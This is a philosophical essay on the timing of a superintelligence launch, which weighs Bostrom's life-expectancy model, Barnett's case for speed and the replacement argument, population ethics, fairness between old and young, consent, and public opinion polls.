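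Bostrom replied that the first model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out distribution and risk aversion. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. Some people also care about equality of outcomes, and a lottery would leave a few people with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing.

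The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If people launch at a 32% risk, then under the basic model it would be equally acceptable to kill 32% of them for the benefit of the others. The reader also thought that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the lottery, because it leaves survivors who can have children.

Bostrom's reply shows that nobody should read the 97% as permission. But he concedes that a sum of expected life-years cannot distinguish a risky technology from a massacre, and that some other principle has to rule the massacre out. If that principle forbids imposing death on people who have not agreed to it, it also counts against the launch, since most of the people exposed to a 32% risk would not have agreed to that risk. If the principle forbids only deliberate killing, it may not count against the launch.

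### Would the wait ever end?

The same reader wondered whether the model would recommend waiting forever. People alive today have 40 years left on average, and people alive next year will too. If the best wait is three years now, it might seem that it will still be three years next year.

In the basic model, people who recalculate the best wait every year still launch on the date they first planned, because the risk falls as they wait and the threshold for launching stays the same. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best wait is 8.8 years at the outset. After one year the risk is 47.5% and the best wait is 7.8 years. After five years the risk is 38.7% and 3.8 years remain. The best wait is zero when the risk reaches 32%.

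With realistic death rates, the objection has a little merit. By the planned date, some of the people the calculation covered will have died, and children who can wait longer will have been born. If each year's population chose the date again, the launch in the 20% case would slip by about a year, but it would still happen as long as safety research kept making progress.

In the basic model, if research stopped making progress, launching immediately would be best at any risk below 97%. Never launching is best only when the risk is too high to accept and will not fall. With 3% discounting and no improvement in quality of life, it is best at any permanent risk above 44%.

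Bostrom worries about endless delay for psychological and political reasons. People often care far more about immediate downsides than about slightly later ones, so they might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group of them might prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one company, country or international body had full control over the date.

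## Whether only people alive today should count

Bostrom worked out his launch dates for people who are already alive, without saying that they are the only ones who matter. Barnett goes further. He thinks policy should usually serve the people alive today, or soon to exist, and that this is a reason to speed AI up. His case, which he makes across several essays and online exchanges, runs roughly as follows:

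1. Nobody can predict how the timing of AI will affect the world millions of years from now, so we should judge it by its effects over the next few decades.
2. If we gave full weight to everyone who might ever live, the people alive today would hardly matter, and a morality with that result is unacceptable.
3. If AI wiped out humanity, an AI civilisation would carry on, so eight billion lives are at stake and not the whole future.
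4. People alive today stand to gain more from faster AI than they stand to lose from the added risk.
5. So we should speed AI up, or at least not slow it down.

Any one of the first three premises is meant to be enough to exclude the far future from the calculation. But the argument also needs the claim that people alive today would gain. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, though he says he would reject the appeal to future generations even if the risk were higher.

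### Predicting the far future

Barnett asks why anyone should trust a forecast of what an AI policy will do over billions of years when experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would do more good than harm in the very long run.

Extinction is unusual because some of its distant effects are easy to predict, as Habryka argued in an exchange with Bostrom about the launch-date paper. Plans for nuclear waste or the climate a century from now involve a lot of guesswork, but if everyone in a country is dead, that country won't exist in a hundred years.

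Barnett replies that supporters of a delay must also show that it would change the long-term outcome. If AI will end up running the world whatever we do, a pause may only postpone that, and its effects will fade over a long enough period. This is a fair demand, but meeting it doesn't require certainty. If a pause lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%, humanity survives in one more case out of a hundred. Whether a pause would do that depends mostly on what safety researchers can achieve in a few years. That is hard to forecast, but the case for speed also relies on a difficult forecast, about whether AI will cure ageing.

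Some people favour delay more generally because they think huge decisions call for extra care. Barnett knows of no case in history where this reasoning clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more cautiously. He also starts from a presumption of liberty, and making a whole society cautious takes coercion. But the Industrial Revolution is a weak test because it was never likely to kill everyone at once. We also wouldn't hear from any species that went extinct through its own inventions, even if caution would have saved it.

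### Eight billion against 10^23

One argument against counting only people alive today goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Any global catastrophe would be terrible for the people in it, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden set out this reasoning in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, then question how much it sets extinction apart, since other ways of helping people can also have lasting benefits in standard population models.

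Barnett objects that if more than 10^23 people might one day live, everyone alive today becomes "a rounding error". He is right about the arithmetic, since that number is about 12 trillion times the present population. If we simply add up lives, saving everyone now alive is worth no more than raising the probability of that future by one in 12 trillion.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a smaller-scale example. A donor can spend $4,500 either to save a child from malaria, giving the child another 70 good years, or to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would mean a hundred quadrillion more lives, the second gift adds ten lives on average, or 700 years of life, but many people would still save the child.

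The child's life counts for no less on the impersonal view. She counts as much as each future person, just as she counts as much as each of the other 8.3 billion people alive now, and nobody thinks that makes her worthless. The problem is how much people could be required to sacrifice once everyone's welfare is added up. With Thornley's numbers, a total utilitarian would want everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living in return for a less than one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of a long and good future.

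Someone can deny that that sum should settle the question and still give future people some weight. They might treat humanity's survival as one important good among several, worth a few years of delay but not every possible sacrifice. Even if future people's interests don't outweigh everything else, it takes a further argument to show that they don't count.

### Making people happy and making happy people

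Jan Narveson gave that argument a slogan in 1973 when he wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral about making happy people". A couple who decide not to have a child, even one who would have been happy, wrong nobody, because no child exists to miss out. Thornley traces the appeal of person-affecting views to two claims: that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If both are true, the 10^23 people who would never be born after an extinction lose nothing.

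"Neutral" is hard to define here. In *Population axiology*, Greaves explains a problem that the philosopher John Broome pointed out. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then the world without her is exactly as good as one where she has a mediocre life, and exactly as good as one where she has a wonderful life. Her mediocre life and her wonderful life would then be equally good, which is absurd.

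Philosophers also disagree about what neutrality permits. On what Thornley calls a hard view, it is wrong to make existing people worse off to create new, happy people. On a soft view, this is permissible if the new lives are good enough, but it is never required. So people today could choose a delay that makes them worse off for the sake of later generations, but they could also refuse it without doing anything wrong.

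### A child born during the delay

Counting everyone alive now is only one way to decide who matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay AI by ten years. Ana is three. Ben will be born in two months whatever the government decides. Cleo will be born in year five, but only if AI is delayed. Otherwise, her parents will lead slightly different lives and conceive a different child, Dan. The table assumes that a person begins to exist at birth.

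| Who counts | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who exist now (presentism) | yes | no | no |
| People who will exist whatever we choose (necessitarianism) | yes | yes | no |
| Everyone who does or will in fact exist (actualism) | yes | yes | only if the delay happens |
| Everyone who might exist (the impersonal view) | yes | yes | yes |

Now suppose that Cleo would die at four of a leukaemia that AI would have cured by then without the delay, and that Dan would live to 80. On the impersonal view, the delay replaces an 80-year life with a four-year one, which is a reason against it. Presentists and necessitarians count neither child, so for them Cleo's death does not count against the delay.

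Actualism gives the oddest result. If the government delays AI, Cleo will exist and Dan won't, so only her four years count, and they favour the delay. If it doesn't, Dan will exist, and his 80 years count in favour of speed. Considering only these two children, whichever choice the government makes turns out to be the better one. Greaves objects that which outcome is better can't depend on which one happens.

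Leaving out future people therefore doesn't always help the case for speed. People born during a delay also miss out on cures that come late, but a strict person-affecting view ignores them. Barnett's count of deaths during a ten-year delay would have to exclude its roughly 40 million young children, apart from any who, like Ben, were already on the way.

A worse problem for presentism comes from Greaves, who imagines two futures with the same number of people, none of whom exist yet. In one they live in bliss and in the other in hell. If only present people matter, the two futures are equally good. By the same reasoning, an AI that looked after everyone alive today and tormented everyone born later would be no worse than one that looked after both groups. Many philosophers with person-affecting sympathies avoid this by counting miserable lives in full, even those of people who might never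 exist, while staying neutral about happy ones. This gives them a reason to slow AI down if haste makes widespread suffering more likely, however few of the people alive today would suffer.

### The non-identity problem

Cleo and Dan illustrate what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A child conceived even seconds later would probably come from a different sperm cell and so be a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts that Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. A decision about the speed of AI would probably have a similarly large effect on who is born.

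In one of Parfit's cases, a community chooses to use up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then becomes much worse. The people who live later would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, and their lives are still worth living, so the choice was not bad for any of them. If a choice can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong. A few philosophers accept this conclusion, but most think the reasoning must contain a mistake.

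Suppose a rushed AI launch makes everyone alive today richer and healthier but leaves their great-grandchildren under a dictatorship, with lives only just worth living. A slower launch would have led to different great-grandchildren, who would have been free and happy. On a strict person-affecting view, the rushed launch wronged nobody, because the great-grandchildren living under the dictatorship would not otherwise have existed.

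Some philosophers revise the view by matching each person in one future with a counterpart in the other, even though they are different people. On these "wide" views, the future with happy great-grandchildren is the better choice, since there will be great-grandchildren either way. But if humanity goes extinct, the great-grandchildren who would have lived have no counterparts, so they don't count. Someone who holds a wide view should therefore object to a lasting dictatorship for the sake of the people who would live under it, but to extinction only for the sake of the people it kills.

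Giving up the person-affecting idea solves the problem but brings others. If we want the largest total of well-being, then for any population with wonderful lives, some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". Thornley thinks impersonal views are better on balance. He uses imagined cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face problems similar to their rivals' or stop being very person-affecting. Greaves is less optimistic about every option. Several proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the requirements that seem compelling at first, so choosing a theory seems to require deciding which intuition one least minds giving up.

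### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett addresses another argument to people who do count future lives. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to spread through the galaxy, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build a civilisation that did so. He calls this "a catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but it would not lead to "astronomical waste" in Bostrom's sense.

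Every generation dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values. Barnett is not convinced that, from an impartial standpoint, being replaced by AIs would be much worse than being replaced by later humans. He suspects that those who disagree are attached to the human species as a category, much as a nationalist may care more about the nation's survival than about the people who live in it.

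One reply is that AIs may have no experiences. A galaxy full of busy machines might then be worth nothing, a future Bostrom described as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this reply is confused, because he sees no good reason to suppose that only biological brains can produce anything of moral value. Many people who worry about AI agree with him that consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. If they are right, AIs could be conscious, but the particular AIs that took over might not be.

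Others doubt that the AIs would want anything valuable. In a reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one critic argues that the kind of beings who come to exist may matter far more than how many there are, and that other humans who think hard about their values have at least some tendency to reach similar conclusions. Another critic says that shared genes and culture tie us to our descendants much more closely than training ties us to an AI. Barnett answers that future AIs won't be arbitrary minds, because human data and human training methods will shape them. He also suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments, to see whether they still sound impartial.

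How the AIs came to power also matters. If an AI had killed eight billion people, that would be some evidence that it cared little about anyone else's welfare, perhaps including the welfare of the AIs it later built.

Barnett's considered view is that somebody could make a good impartial case for preferring a human future, but that supporters of delay rarely do, and that we should suspend judgement until they do. This may not be enough to support his argument. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one on average, extinction would still lose a tenth of the future's value. A tenth of 10^23 lives is 10^22, which is still vastly more than the eight billion people alive today. If the AI civilisation would be worth more than ours, the same calculation would give us a reason to welcome the takeover, which Barnett certainly doesn't. The eight billion deaths decide the matter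 only if the two civilisations would be almost exactly equal in value, or if we give up on estimates of this kind. So in practice, the replacement argument seems to depend heavily on the claim that nobody can predict the far future.

### Why the living may want caution anyway

If these arguments fail to persuade, we might count only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, so extinction tomorrow would deprive them of some 330 billion years of life in total, even if AI would never have helped anyone live longer.

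Barnett has suggested that speeding up AI looks like the pragmatic personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. He cites Jones in support of the general point, but Jones's planner accepts high risks only when the alternative is never having AI. One of Barnett's critics, who was in their mid-twenties and unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years, thought slowing AI was well worth it even for purely selfish reasons.

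The hope of a very long life can also be a reason for caution. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, points out that people who count only the living should become afraid of catastrophe again once they have a modest chance of living much longer by some particular means. Suppose a woman with 40 years left thinks ordinary medicine has a one-in-ten chance of giving her another thousand. She now expects 140 years on average, so she would lose more than three times as many expected years in a catastrophe.

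Fast AI could also hurt people alive today in less drastic ways, for instance by causing mass unemployment or putting great power in a few hands before governments can react. A person-affecting calculation should include those harms too, and a model that tracks only deaths and life-years will leave out most of them.

### Do people want humanity to go on?

Living people also have wishes about what happens after they die. Kulveit complained that Bostrom's paper leaves out ordinary things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but noted that concern for one's children favours a longer wait while concern for one's parents favours a shorter one.

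Habryka was much harsher, comparing the paper's moral standpoint to a sociopath's. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another participant found the comparison unfair, arguing that many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism, because it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is the kind thing to do while existing people are suffering. But that participant agreed with Kulveit that it is odd to count how long and how well people live and ignore what they care about.

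As evidence that people care little about future generations, Barnett again points to falling birth rates, and adds that people save little for distant descendants and argue in politics almost entirely about the living. Emissions have kept rising through decades of debate about climate change, which might otherwise look like an exception. He also cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad" when asked the question in its simplest form. Most of those participants saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people than between the 80% catastrophe and one that kills everybody. But more participants thought extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention to its long-term consequences, so the first result may partly reflect what people happened to have in mind.

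Saving and birth rates are poor evidence of how much people care about humanity's survival. As one critic told Barnett, a family that saves money for the year 2300 does almost nothing for humanity's survival, so people may not do it because they know it wouldn't help. Someone who wants only one child, or none, may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any.

Habryka imagines asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody alive would die any sooner, but he is very confident that nearly every politician would call this an extreme catastrophe. Another critic pointed to how bleak the same idea is in the film *Children of Men*. Mogensen starts from a similar puzzle in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many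 of them horribly and too early, and the main difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. People evidently think this matters, though it is hard to say exactly why.

Governments do plan for people who aren't born yet. Habryka mentioned rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens, and may even harm future generations on net by leaving them large debts. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" would be less wrong as a crude description of governments than "benefit everyone who might ever live". Habryka didn't dispute that people care less about the future than about the present, but he objected that the paper treats them as if they didn't care about the future at all.

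Barnett accepts that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubts that it outweighs their concern about getting Alzheimer's disease or losing their parents. He may be right, but concern for the future doesn't have to be that strong to matter here. A willingness to give up a tenth of one's life expectancy for later generations was enough to lengthen Bostrom's eight-month wait to 11 years. No one has measured whether people would give up that much.

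### Acting without settling the question

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that only people alive today count and a 30% chance that future people count too. If she acts only on the likelier view, she ignores something she thinks has a 30% chance of being enormously important.

She could instead weight what is at stake on each view by how likely the view is to be right. Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, this method tends to push people towards the total view or something close to it, even if they think such views are probably wrong. With 10^23 possible future lives, a one-in-a-million credence in such a view still gives them the weight of 10^17 lives, compared with 8.3 billion people alive today. Anyone who rejected the impersonal view because it made the interests of people alive today negligible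 will therefore face the same problem with this method. The method also assumes that a unit of value on one view can be compared with a unit on the other, which is far from clear.

Bostrom says that his analysis leaves out other important factors, and he suggests that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where each view gets influence in proportion to how plausible it is and the delegates bargain. Delegates for future generations would give up almost anything to lower the risk of extinction and would hardly mind a few years' delay, while delegates for people alive today would care about both the risk and the delay. The two groups could probably agree to delay AI while safety was improving quickly and to stop waiting once it wasn't.

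The two views might not differ much in practice. On either view, there is little reason to support a delay that makes AI no safer. For people alive today, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 0.08 percentage points in the middle case, or by 0.76 points if AI would have prevented every death. For humanity as a whole, about a ten-thousandth of a point would be enough on Ord's figures. The choice between the views matters when the cut in risk falls between those limits. Someone who expects a one-year pause to cut the risk by a full point can support it without deciding whether Cleo counts.

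## Whose claims are strongest among the living

Bostrom's model of the best launch date averages over everyone alive. A delay that is best on such an average can be very good for teenagers and terrible for their grandparents.

Suppose a woman of 85 and a boy of 15 live in the same rich country. Suppose also that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety research would cut that to 10%. At death rates typical of such a country, she has roughly a 20% chance of living through those ten years, and he has about a 99.5% chance. The last three rows of the table assume that AI would add 20 years to each of their lives.

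| | Woman of 85 | Boy of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living ten more years without AI | 20% | 99.5% |
| Chance of living to benefit if AI launches today | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of living to benefit if AI launches in ten years | 18% | 90% |
| Average years left if AI launches today | 21 | 68 |
| Average years left if AI launches in ten years | 10 | 77 |
| Average years left if AI never launches | 6 | 65 |

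The delay shortens her life by 11 years on average and lengthens his by 9, although a catastrophe would be equally likely to kill either of them. She should prefer a launch today unless it has more than about a 60% chance of killing her. He should prefer to wait even if the research achieves nothing, because he would almost certainly get ten more years of life before facing the danger. If AI instead gave each of them the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, the delay would cut her average from 1,120 years to about 260 and raise his from 1,120 to about 1,260.

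She may also consider other people's interests. If the boy is her grandson and she values his years as much as her own, a launch today gives them a combined 89 years and a delay gives them 87, so she should be almost indifferent. With two grandsons of that age, she should prefer the delay. Bostrom expects such feelings to roughly cancel out across the population.

### The sick and the poor

A 40-year-old with three years to live has much the same reasons for haste as the 85-year-old. Bostrom says people who are poor or miserable also have more reason for haste, because the lives they would be risking are worse and the possible benefit is the same.

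Bostrom thinks people in poor countries can't wait longer for AI's benefits than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap is much smaller when measured by the average remaining years of everyone alive, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer years left.

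His argument works only if the benefits reach poor people reasonably soon, and HIV drugs did not. A woman of 75 whose country would get a new drug 20 years after everyone else will probably die before it arrives, whether or not AI is slowed, but a catastrophe would kill her as soon as everyone else. Faster AI could expose her to the same danger as a rich woman of her age and give her almost none of the medical benefit, though she might still gain if AI made food or electricity cheaper.

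### Who counts as worse off?

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours speed. The worst-off generally have less to lose from a launch and more to gain, and people who are old or sick can't wait for better odds.

But it isn't obvious who is worse off when the good is life. The 85-year-old has little time left, but she has already had 70 years more than the boy. To compare ways of judging this, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy, which would let whoever receives it live to 50.

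The table applies five ways of counting to this case. One of them, proportional shortfall, comes from health economics and measures the share of a person's remaining healthy life an illness takes away. *Severity and death* gives the example that losing 20 of 40 remaining quality-adjusted years is as severe as losing 2 of 4.

| Who is worse off | Who has the stronger claim to the dose | Effect on the best launch date |
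|---|---|---|
| The person with the fewest years left | The 20-year-old, with 10 years left instead of 20 | Earlier |
| The person who has lived the fewest years so far | The 10-year-old | Later |
| The person who will have the fewest years in total | Neither, since both would die at 30 | Earlier, in Bostrom's view |
| The person who loses the largest share of their remaining years | The 20-year-old, who loses two thirds instead of half | Earlier |
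| Anyone who will die before about 70 | Neither, since both would | Later |

Bostrom finds it implausible that a 10-year-old has a stronger claim than a 20-year-old just because he has lived for less time. He thinks the two claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

Someone who cares about the total length of people's lives can favour the younger of two hospital patients and still think that the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old in Bostrom's example have equal claims. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, reports strong public support for giving a ventilator to the younger patient even when both would gain the same number of years. He suggests that the younger patient deserves more life because she has had less of it, though he notes that some East Asian societies don't share this preference for the young.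 A patient who doesn't get a ventilator dies now, so the younger one would have the shorter life in total, whereas in Bostrom's example both would die at 30.

Counting total years seems the most defensible of the five, but it doesn't clearly favour speed. Bostrom extrapolates recent gains in life expectancy in rich countries and concludes that people around 80 will have the shortest total lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. At today's death rates, the 85-year-old will live to 91 on average and the 15-year-old to 80. Medicine would have to add 11 years to the 15-year-old's life before the 85-year-old's became the shorter one, but life expectancy at 65 has been rising by only about a year per decade.

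Bostrom also ranks people by how long they would live without AI. If we rank them by how their lives actually turn out, the worst-off people in the example are those a catastrophe kills at 15. A woman who dies at 91 while waiting for a cure has had one of the longest lives in history. So giving priority to the worse off can favour caution if we judge people by the lives they end up having rather than by their prospects before the launch.

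### A full life by seventy

The idea that old people have had their share of life long predates the debate about AI. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, begins with the case against it, which is that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, however short. If rescuers at an accident pass over a cancer patient because she has only six months to live, she suffers a second injustice in addition to the cancer.

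Harris then describes the "fair innings" argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket. On this view, everyone should have an equal chance to reach about 70, and later years are a bonus that can be given up when someone younger needs help to get that far. Harris sees a difficulty with the threshold. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine, they should have equal chances because both are under 70, but the 30-year-old can say that 40 already looks like a good long life to her. Someone younger could make the same argument against her, and so on, which would lower the threshold towards zero. Harris thinks a rough version might still work if it applied only when it was impossible to save both patients and reasonable people would agree that only one was nearing old age.

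The economist Alan Williams extended the idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) to include the quality of a person's life as well as its length. He concluded that fairness requires favouring the young even more than we would if we only wanted the most health for the money. Williams counted himself among those who should give way, and *One and done?* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

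Health authorities disagree about whether younger patients should take priority. According to *Systemising triage*, which compares guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic, intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand would favour patients who had "lived through fewer life stages" when medical priority was similar. Spain's health ministry rejected the idea as a violation of equal human dignity.

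The fair innings argument favours delay, provided that the delay makes AI safer. Unlike a single dialysis machine, a cure could eventually go to everybody, but there can be only one launch date. Launching early for the sake of the 85-year-old exposes the 15-year-old to a greater risk of dying before he has had his innings. This is close to the kind of forced choice Harris had in mind.

But age is a crude measure of how much someone has had from life. Davies (2023), writing at 34 in *Healthcare Priorities*, remarks that some people over 70 have had worse lives overall than someone like Davies would have had by dying at 34. Poverty, racism or disability may have taken much of what those years could have offered. Davies thinks fairness can't justify putting old people last but may justify putting children first, since anyone who dies in childhood is certainly among the worst-off. Surveys that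 compare only the very young with the very old don't show which of these policies people support. In one that Davies cites, 94% of people preferred to save a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old, but more than half gave no answer when the patients were 2 and 8.

Bostrom considers a stronger "full cup" claim that years after about 70 add little to a person's life, however many there are. MacLean (2024) similarly argues that a life's value comes from what a person achieves and how well she lives up to her ideals, so most people gain nothing by living beyond a reasonable age. If so, the best launch date would be significantly later, because much of the hoped-for benefit is extra years and success would therefore be worth less. The young would also have the stronger claims, since they haven't yet reached 70 and an early launch might stop them from getting there.

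Bostrom rejects this because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful AI might remove. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for these patients systematically underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

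This is a good reply to the full cup argument but not to the fair innings argument. Someone can think that the woman's 90th year would be as valuable to her as the boy's 20th would be to him, and still think he should have a chance at his 20th before she gets her 90th.

### Claims to a treatment nobody has invented

The 85-year-old wants a drug that nobody has designed yet, unlike the dialysis patients, who want a machine that exists. One of Barnett's critics argued online that she has no legal or moral right to the drug. Scientists don't owe anyone their future work, except perhaps where the public has already paid for it. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, the patients it would have saved can't sue her. The critic thought they couldn't sue even if someone had forced her to retire. Barnett answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone can sue, because the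 patient still dies.

The critic is probably correct that no such right exists, but a strong interest can support a claim without one. A child with a rare disease has no right to make any particular chemist work on it. Her need is still a good reason for a government to pay for research, and a government that wanted to ban the research would owe her a justification. The 85-year-old has the same kind of claim. A government that slows AI should take her probable loss into account and be able to say what it expects to gain from the delay.

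A claim like hers can be outweighed more easily than a right. Most people think a 15-year-old does have a right not to have strangers expose him to a serious risk of death. If that is correct, she can ask for cures to come as soon as possible, but her need alone doesn't entitle anyone to risk his life. Her case is stronger if the risk to him is very small, since people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive.

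### One large loss and many small risks

People often do more for a particular person in danger (an "identified life") than for a larger number they can't identify ("statistical lives"). The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a sick girl's operation but resist a small tax that would prevent future deaths in hospitals.

Josh Cason spoke for identified people, but if cures are slow to arrive and spread, most of those who would die because of a delay are people nobody can identify yet. The victims of a catastrophe would be easy to identify, because they would be everyone, but nobody knows whether it will happen. Sympathy for people we can see is therefore a poor guide to who would lose from a delay.

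A different question is whether small losses to many people can outweigh one person's large loss. In Harris's example, simple addition favors a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month each over one that gives 1,000 people another ten years each, because it adds slightly more life in total. Yet many would prefer the second drug.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy. They compare the strongest individual objection on each side rather than adding up losses. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known of them, imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

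Risk makes this method hard to apply. In the example of the 85-year-old and the 15-year-old, she would lose 11 expected years from the delay, and he would lose 9 from an immediate launch. If contractualists compare people's prospects in advance, her objection to the delay is slightly stronger than his to an immediate launch, and it would stay stronger even if she were the only old person in a world of billions of teenagers. If they compare what people may actually suffer, his objection is much stronger, because he would lose about 65 years by dying in a catastrophe. But the second comparison ignores how unlikely a death is, so it would seem to rule out air travel.

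The number of people affected surely matters in some cases. Savulescu describes a survey about a coastguard who can reach either a lifeboat with one person or another with five. Of 109 members of the public, 107 would save the five, and two would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. The same people seem unlikely to let one 85-year-old's claim decide when AI is launched for everybody.

Savulescu also uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone who could be anyone alive would care about the average person's prospects, which is what Bostrom calculates. She would probably also want protection against the worst outcomes, since she might be unlucky.

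### Who has agreed to the risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Häggström says that Sam Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whom a new OpenAI model might endanger.

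Medical consent does not extend easily to whole societies. If every person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people. Without a veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, individuals can't opt out, so it is wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In August 2025 he saw no sign of this. He applies the same standard when he complains that Bostrom ignores consent and calls for a solid majority to approve any launch.

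People would also have to know how many times they would be taking the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI, and he calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity's chance of having survived would be slightly below one half.

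Häggström and Decker make different predictions about whether people would risk death for a much longer life. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström predicts that most people would respond with disbelief and a swear word if offered a thousand-year life at some risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker believes that everyone alive would accept *some* risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people take small risks every day for lesser pleasures. Both could be right if the risk people would accept is small enough, but neither offers any data.

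Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure. Nobody has asked the families either. This is a fair objection to people who speak on behalf of the dying, but it also applies to people who argue for a pause, because nobody has asked the dying whether they would accept one.

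The lack of consent counts more heavily against a launch than against a delay, because consent normally protects people from having dangerous things done to them and does not entitle them to a treatment. But a majority vote would not protect everyone whose life is at stake. Terminally ill people are a small minority and would lose any vote in which people followed their self-interest. Children, who make up nearly a third of the world's population and have the most years to lose, usually can't vote.

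### What the polls can tell

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, 64% of American adults said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

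Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people of 60 or older, as self-interest would predict. But the younger group may have had other reasons. A 58-year-old truck driver in the same article worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and many people in their twenties may be just as worried about finding work. Neither account of the poll gives results by health, so we can't tell from them whether seriously ill people want AI to go faster.

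The pollsters also asked about the speed of AI in general, without mentioning cures or extinction. Someone who answers "too fast" may be thinking of chatbots in schools and might still want AI to speed up medical research, while someone who answers "about right" may never have considered that AI could kill her. To learn whether people consent to the gamble, pollsters would have to describe both the danger and the years of life people might gain, and compare the answers of old and young, sick and healthy. They would also have to poll people outside the United States, where about 96% of those at risk live.

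## What can still be gained while the most dangerous AI is slowed

Policies that slow AI can have very different effects on someone waiting for a cure, depending on what they slow. The table compares four such policies.

| What is slowed | What people keep | What they wait for or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable general models | Existing models, and new medical tools based on them | Discoveries that need abilities no present model has, and the growth that would follow |
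| Release of finished models | Existing models | Whatever the new model would have done for them during the wait |
| Uses of existing models | Progress towards stronger models | Benefits they already have |
| All AI research | Existing tools, without improvements | Stronger models, new specialised medical tools and safety research |

Patients would lose little at first if developers stopped training stronger general models. Drugs already in trials, such as rentosertib, would stay on schedule. Companies could still gain a lot from existing models, since most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. But the largest hoped-for benefits, from reversing ageing to double-digit economic growth, probably depend on models that don't exist yet. Stopping would postpone those benefits, and people who died in the meantime would miss them.

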